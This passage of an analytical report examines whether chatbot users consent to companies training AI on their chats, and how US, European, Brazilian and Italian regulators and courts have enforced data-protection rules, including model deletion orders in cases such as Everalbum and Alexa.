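| Never saw the setting | 530 | 830 |
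| **Included in training by default** | **930** | **930** |
| Included if training were off by default | 400 | 100 |

Both companies could report that 93% of their users take part in training. But the number who would agree if asked could be from 400 to 930 at Company A and from 100 to 930 at Company B, depending on what the people who never saw the setting think. Turning training off by default would not reveal this number either, because it would leave out people who would agree but never saw the setting. The table also treats everyone who saw the setting and objected as having opted out. In practice, some of them do nothing, and the company would count them as participants too.

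The survey by Malki and colleagues can be used to divide real people roughly in this way. Of 211 participants, 150 did not know that they could opt out and 15 had opted out, which leaves 46 who knew about the option but had not used it. (The paper gives 41, which does not fit its other figures.) Fewer than a quarter of the 196 who had not opted out could therefore have deliberately chosen to stay in.

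### Whether disclosure and an opt-out amount to consent

OpenAI tells users that data sharing is on by default and explains how to turn it off. Defenders of this approach can argue that adults agree to a use if they have been told about it, can refuse it and keep using the service. *The Economics of "Opt-Out" Versus "Opt-In" Privacy Rules* (2017), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that opt-out rules are better in most cases. It notes that US federal law uses both approaches, with opt-in for children's online data and opt-out under a law on financial information.

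Opt-in rules have drawbacks for both companies and users. Kraft and colleagues estimated that Apple's tracking prompt cut app publishers' advertising revenue from US Apple users by 21%, and University of Hamburg's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* (2025) reports that small online businesses lost sales revenue. A chatbot company that had to ask before training on users' data would lose training data instead. If most people barely mind such training, as Malki and colleagues found, a default-on setting also saves them a decision.

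King and colleagues object that this system leaves users to investigate what companies do. They cite research showing that reading the privacy policies people encounter would take hundreds of hours, and found that OpenAI alone relied on at least six documents. A participant in Malki and colleagues' study said, "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for".

The two sides disagree mainly about what it means when users do nothing. Kraft and colleagues call this "implicit consent". The term is convenient for comparing two systems, but it groups people who decided to accept a use with people who never heard of it. Inaction is better evidence of agreement when a company has made sure that users saw and understood the notice, and when they lose nothing by refusing.

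Opting out later is also a poor substitute for being asked first. It cannot reverse training that has already happened, as Hamburg's data protection authority (2025) warned Meta users. Judging by the survey evidence, most users who do not opt out have not consented in the ordinary sense, though a company may still have a lawful basis for training that does not require consent.

### Concern and continued use

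People who say they are worried about chatbots often keep using them. Of the ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had asked ChatGPT about health and 35% about their finances. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a security company's survey of 1,500 people in the US and UK, found that 84% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots, not necessarily about privacy, yet used them at least weekly. According to Pew Research Center (2026), about half of US adults use chatbots, although more Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on them than a positive one.

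One explanation is that people weigh the risk and decide that the service is worth it. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of chatbots in group chats, in which even well-informed users typically kept using the chatbots because they were useful. Others have given up on protecting their privacy, like the participant in Malki and colleagues' survey who said that "not using the app doesn't even protect you".

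Some people may not notice how much they disclose. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a small study in which participants used a privacy panel inside a chatbot. Several said afterwards that it had made them think more about what they shared, and one had "never really thought of it before". This awareness may fade after the study, but the answers suggest that these participants had not previously weighed their privacy against the benefits of using a chatbot.

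The gap between concern and behaviour is also smaller than opt-out rates suggest, because people protect themselves in other ways. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, about half of users said they kept sensitive information out of chatbots or always edited it when possible. These are self-reports, and a person who types "I'm suffering from depression, what can I do?" may not think of that as sensitive data.

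People can express concern in a survey without giving anything up, so their answers cannot show how many would refuse training on their data if they had to choose, or what they would sacrifice to avoid it. A company could find out more by randomly giving new users a default-on setting, a default-off setting or a screen that requires a choice. It could then ask them a month later what they had chosen and whether they still agreed with it.

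## What regulators and courts have enforced

Most chatbot users have never decided whether a company may train on their chats, so their protection depends largely on the law. Regulators enforce only some of the rules, and their cases show which ones have made companies lose money or models.

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The United States has no general federal consumer privacy law. The FTC relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond*, by the privacy lawyers Freeman and Bowling (2026), sets out the test for each. A company deceives people if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the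 benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

If a company promised Ana that it would never train on her chats and then did, the FTC would have a straightforward deception case. If the company had promised nothing, the FTC would probably have to argue unfairness, and it would struggle to show that training on one chat about a lease caused substantial injury. The law therefore works best against companies that break specific promises, and a company can reduce its risk by promising less.

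The FTC also has limited power to recover money. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not recover consumers' losses or a company's profits under one of the main provisions it sues under. Freeman and Bowling write that the FTC under President Biden then signalled that it would use other penalties more, including model deletion orders, which require a company to destroy improperly obtained data and the models built from it.

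The FTC first issued such an order in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter argued that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from "any algorithm developed using it" (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024).

### Everalbum, Kurbo and Alexa

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing and organising photos. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that from September 2017 Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to create four datasets for developing facial recognition. It used the technology developed with one of these datasets in the app and to build services it sold to businesses, but it did not give those customers the photos.

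From July 2018, Everalbum told users that it would apply facial recognition only if they turned it on. But it was already on for most users, and they could not turn it off until April 2019. The company also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

Everalbum went from storing photos to sorting them to selling facial recognition, which fits Koops's definition of function creep well. But the FTC's case was based on the company's false statements. If Everalbum had described its plans accurately from the start, the FTC would have had a much weaker case against the same use.

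The second order concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered to children as young as eight. COPPA, a children's privacy law, requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from children under 13. According to the FTC, hundreds of children signed up as over 13, later changed their birth dates to younger ages, and could still use the app. The FTC objected to how WW had collected and kept the data, but did not describe any new use of it.

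Kurbo is therefore weak evidence about function creep, but it shows how far a deletion order can extend. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, WW had to destroy algorithms built even partly from the children's data, which was the first such order under COPPA.

Amazon's Alexa case is closer to chatbots. Alexa stores requests as both sound recordings and text transcripts. Amazon told users they could delete their recordings, but it kept some transcripts in other databases, where it could use them for product development. More than 800,000 children had Alexa profiles, and the FTC said their recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. According to an FTC article on the case, 30,000 employees could open users' recordings for at least a year, and many of those employees had no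 business need to do so.

| | Everalbum, 2021 | WW's Kurbo, 2022 | Amazon's Alexa, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Storing and organising photos | Tracking children's food, activity and weight | Answering spoken requests |
| New use | Developing facial recognition, including for business customers | None described; the collection lacked parental consent | Improving speech recognition with data that Amazon should have deleted |
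| Data to delete | Photos from deactivated accounts; facial data from users who had not consented | Children's data collected without proper notice and consent, unless parents later agreed | Inactive child accounts; certain recordings and location data |
| Models to delete | Any facial recognition model developed with users' photos | Any algorithm derived from the data | None listed |
| Penalty | None | $1.5 million | $25 million |

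Everalbum, like OkCupid, paid no fine because Section 5 doesn't allow fines for a first offence. COPPA does, so the law protects young children's data more strongly than Ana's. Even so, Amazon's $25 million penalty equalled only about 23 minutes of its 2023 sales.

Amazon also appears to have kept its existing speech models. The order forbids it from creating or improving any data product with recordings that users have asked it to delete, but the FTC's announcement mentions no duty to destroy products it had already improved with them. Everalbum and WW, both much smaller companies, had to destroy the models as well as the data.

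In 2024 the FTC ordered the antivirus company Avast to delete browsing data and any models built from it. Avast had sold the data to more than 100 companies while advertising that its software protected privacy. It also paid $16.5 million. Freeman and Bowling report that $15.3 million of this went to 103,152 people, or about $148 each.

### Quiet changes to terms

In February 2024 the FTC warned that a company might break the law if it began training AI on users' data and told them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. This account of the FTC's post, *Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive* (2024), relies on long extracts in The Trichordist's *Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive* (2025).

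A change to a company's terms is "surreptitious" if the company doesn't clearly tell people about it, and "retroactive" if it applies to data they had already provided. Suppose Ana asked a chatbot about lithium in March, when the terms ruled out training. If the company allowed training in June just by editing a web page, and then used her March chat, the change would be both surreptitious and retroactive. It would be neither if the company emailed her in advance and trained only on chats written after the change.

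The FTC's warning builds on its 2004 settlement with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had changed its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data with other companies, without notifying customers or getting their consent (Security Boulevard, *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data*, 2024). The settlement barred it from applying major policy changes to data it already held unless customers opted in. It also had to give up the $4,608 it had earned by renting out the data.

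The FTC still listed its 2024 warning on its technology blog in August 2026, after a change of government. It had removed other guidance in 2025 under Andrew Ferguson, taking down four years of business guidance that included advice on AI, according to Common Dreams. A presentation published by Privacy Security Academy (2025) classed the 2024 warning as "in" under the new leadership.

The post is guidance rather than a binding rule, so its force comes from Section 5 and cases such as Gateway. A draft FTC policy on the accuracy of AI systems, published in July 2026, supports the post's point about hidden changes. The draft says that a disclosure buried in the terms of service cannot change what consumers expect (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

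Anthropic and GitHub announced their changes in advance, so the warning probably does not apply to them. The hardest case is when a user resumes an old Claude chat, because Anthropic may then train on messages written under the earlier terms. Anthropic could argue that the user was told about the change and chose to continue the chat. The warning gives companies a reason to publicise a new use of data, but it does not require them to leave training off by default.

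### Deletion orders after 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the agency cancelled an order under which Rytr, an AI writing service, had agreed to stop offering a tool for generating customer reviews. The order did not concern personal data, but its cancellation showed that a company's commitments under an order can end early.

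In May 2026, X asked the FTC to end its order against Twitter sixteen years early, at the end of the year. The order concerns Twitter's use of security phone numbers in advertising. X argued partly that removing it would help American leadership in AI. The company shares users' public posts and conversations with Grok, its chatbot, for training by default in the United States, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). In *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, Budington (2026) replied for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that a change of name should not free a company from its privacy duties. Public comments closed on 2 July, after which the commissioners were due to vote.

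The FTC refused one such request, to cancel a 2021 order against the maker of SpyFone, a phone surveillance app, according to an FTC list of its technology cases. In January 2026 it finalised an order against General Motors, which it had accused of selling drivers' location and driving data without adequate consent. The order requires express consent and forbids GM to infer it from silence. A training setting that is on by default relies on that inference, but the order binds only GM and its subsidiary OnStar.

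Still, the FTC has become less likely to require deletion. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said on 30 March 2026 that people viewed deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out. The FTC's settlement over OkCupid's transfer of photos to Clarifai, announced the same day, required no deletion. The agency's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require it either, according to Hughes and Whitford (2026) in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*.

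Meador defended the approach by distinguishing law enforcement from regulation. In his view, a settlement should solve the problem in a particular case, not set rules for a whole industry. Settlements also give the agency binding terms without years of litigation or the risk that a judge rejects its argument. When Everalbum settled, breaking the terms of a final order could cost a company up to $43,280 per violation.

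When a case settles, no court decides whether the original use was lawful, so the next company learns little about where the limits are. The reasons for settling are also weaker reasons for leaving out deletion, since Everalbum also settled and agreed to destroy its models.

### The European opinion on AI models

European regulators can object to a use of data even if the company never lied about it, because the GDPR requires a lawful basis for every use. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained how this requirement applies to AI in Opinion 28/2024, requested by Ireland's regulator. The opinion guides later decisions but does not settle any company's case.

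The board first considered when a model is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. To establish this, a developer must show that the chance of extracting personal data from the model, or of getting it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. A regulator should judge this case by case and cannot simply accept that a model contains no personal data.

The opinion then sets out three steps for a company that wants to rely on legitimate interest:

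1. The company names a lawful and specific interest, such as building a chatbot or detecting fraud.
2. It shows that it needs the personal data and could not achieve the same aim in a less intrusive way.
3. It weighs its interest against people's rights, including what they could reasonably expect. Safeguards such as an easy opt-out can help its case.

For the third step, it matters whether the data was public, where the company got it and what relationship the company had with the person. Ana's lithium question was not public, which weighs against training on it, and her relationship with the company arguably does too. The board did not analyse the GDPR's compatibility test, so its opinion does not settle when a company may train on data it collected for something else, which is the most important issue for function creep.

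Finally, the board considered models that a developer had trained unlawfully. A regulator can fine the developer, order it to delete part or all of the training data, or order it to delete the model. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous before using it, and using it involves no personal data, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation. The unlawful training may then have no effect on whether later use is lawful.

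### Rulings on public posts

In August 2024 Ireland's data regulator, which supervises X's handling of data across the EU, asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X had begun collecting the posts for this purpose on 7 May. Within days of the regulator's request, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made this commitment permanent. The court ended the case without deciding whether the training had been lawful. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training.

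Meta announced that on 27 May 2025 it would start training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It had postponed similar plans in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency order to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May 2025.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and saw no less intrusive way to achieve the same result. They gave weight to the posts already being public and findable through search engines. Meta had also told users about the plan and given them time to object or make their posts private. Because these were emergency proceedings, the court made only a preliminary assessment.

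The judges' reasoning is hard to apply to private chats. Ana did not publish her question about lithium, and a search engine cannot find it. A company could still point to its notice and opt-out, but it could not argue that anyone could already read the data.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, reached a different result on much the same practice. Meta changed its privacy policy on 26 June 2024 to allow training on Brazilians' public posts. On 2 July the ANPD suspended the change and threatened to fine Meta 50,000 reais, then about $9,000, for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD doubted that Meta had a proper legal basis and thought it had told users too little, made it too hard to object and not protected children enough.

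The ANPD lifted the two-month suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to a plan. Meta would notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler objection form that people without accounts could also use, and wait 30 days after the first notices before it began training. It would leave out the data of under-18s until the authority had finished examining the issue. The suspension gave Brazilians better notice and an easier way to object, but it did not make Meta ask for consent.

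### Italy's fine and private chats

Italy's case against OpenAI was more closely related to private chats. In March 2023 the Italian regulator, the Garante, temporarily blocked OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. In late April, days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep new chats out of training. Other regulators and business customers were also putting pressure on OpenAI, so the Italian case may not have been the only reason for the change.

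In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had used personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not informed people properly. It also found that OpenAI had failed to report a data breach and lacked age checks. The regulator ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

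In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the decision, which had imposed the largest penalty in any of these European and Brazilian cases. None of these cases settles whether a company may train on private chats unless users object. The Alexa case involved private speech, but the main issues were children's data and broken promises about deletion.

### The Digital Omnibus and AI training

The EU may settle part of this question by changing the GDPR. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws, in November 2025 and presented it as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. The package's AI amendments, described in European Parliament's *EP approves simplification measures and “nudifier” app ban* (2026), changed the AI Act and took effect in July. They did not change the GDPR's rules on training.

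The changes to the GDPR are still a proposal. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal just because someone could identify a person from it. A developer might then have argued that chats without account details fell outside the law. EU governments rejected the narrower definition in the position they agreed in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They would keep the current definition, add standards for pseudonymisation, and permit some use of sensitive data in AI training with safeguards.

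The main provision for training, now called Article 88bis, is the one that would let developers rely on legitimate interest. Two critical accounts differ on how far it would go:

- Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, calls the legal basis shaky but reports that it would still be the GDPR's existing Article 6, including a right to object.
- noyb's *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* argues that the text would presume that companies' interests outweigh people's rights. It says this would cover chats and posts from decades ago, as well as people who have never been customers of an AI company.

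noyb also points out that the right to object already exists. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. That is weaker than a switch that works without an explanation.

Many companies already rely on legitimate interest, so the change would affect their legal risk more than their behaviour. If noyb is right, regulators would lose much of the third step in the board's opinion, where they weigh the company's interest against people's expectations. But purpose limitation is a separate requirement. Unless the final text overrides it, a company with a lawful basis would still need to show that training on old chats was compatible with the purpose it collected them for.

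Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, Rudl reports. It must then negotiate a common text with the governments. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates them on privacy. Rudl reports that Germany voted against the governments' position in October, while noyb says Germany supported it.

### Speed, remedy and reach

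| Case | Time from first use to first action | Result | People protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil and Meta | Six days | Two-month suspension; better notice and easier objection | Users and non-users in Brazil |
| Ireland and X | Three months | Promise not to use posts from a 12-week period | X users in the EU and EEA |
| Italy and OpenAI | Four months to the block; two years to the fine | Temporary block; court annulled the fine | People in Italy, though the opt-out was worldwide |
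| Everalbum | Over three years | Deletion of data and models | Users of the Ever app |
| Alexa | Five years after Amazon discovered faulty deletion | Fine, data deletion and limits on future use | US Alexa users, especially children |
| Kurbo | Up to eight years | Fine and deletion of data and algorithms | Children under 13 who used the app |

Regulators in Brazil and Ireland acted quickly because Meta and X had made their new uses of data visible. The regulators could stop the training on a preliminary view and investigate later. Acting early matters because data is hard to remove from a trained model. But parents who had pressed "delete" could not see that Amazon had kept the transcripts, so no regulator could have intervened in the first week.

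The American cases were slower, but two of them went further and required companies to destroy models. The American cases reached fewer people because each order binds only the company that signs it. A European regulator can protect users in many countries at once, as Ireland did with X, but those countries then depend on one regulator's willingness to act.

### Checking deletion and removing the advantage

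An empty folder does not prove to a regulator that a company has deleted a model, because copies of the model's files may remain in backups, on engineers' machines or with customers. Amazon's experience suggests that even good-faith attempts at deletion can fail. According to the FTC, Amazon discovered in early 2018 that it was not deleting all location data, and because its repairs were faulty, it did not have the problem fully under control until early 2022.

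Regulators usually check that a company has deleted what it was ordered to by requiring a report from the company. Everalbum had to submit one after a year, and the FTC promised to publish it, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. Outsiders can look for gaps in a published report, but they still depend on what the company chose to include. An independent auditor could go further by comparing training records with storage systems and asking customers to confirm that they had deleted their copies. Auditors could also test whether surviving models recognise deleted data, though a negative result would not prove that every copy was gone.

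Even complete deletion of Everalbum's older models would leave the company with the customers they had attracted and what its engineers had learned while building them. Everalbum had renamed itself Paravision and become a facial recognition supplier before the FTC acted. In 2020 it introduced a model that it said used no data from the Ever app. In February 2021 it settled a class action over its use of Ever photos, according to the law firm Weil.

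Chatbot developers replace their models quickly, sometimes within months, so an order that arrives three years after training may require a company to destroy a model it has already retired. To have much effect, the order would also need to cover later models trained on the old one's answers, and a regulator would need training records to find them. Machine unlearning does not solve this problem, because it is unreliable and works on one model at a time.

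A regulator could remove more of the advantage by taking the profits as well as the model, but the Supreme Court has made that harder for the FTC. In Europe, under the board's opinion, a developer may even be able to keep using an unlawfully trained model if it can show that the model is anonymous. For data like Ana's chats, suspending the plan before training begins would therefore achieve more than ordering deletion years later.
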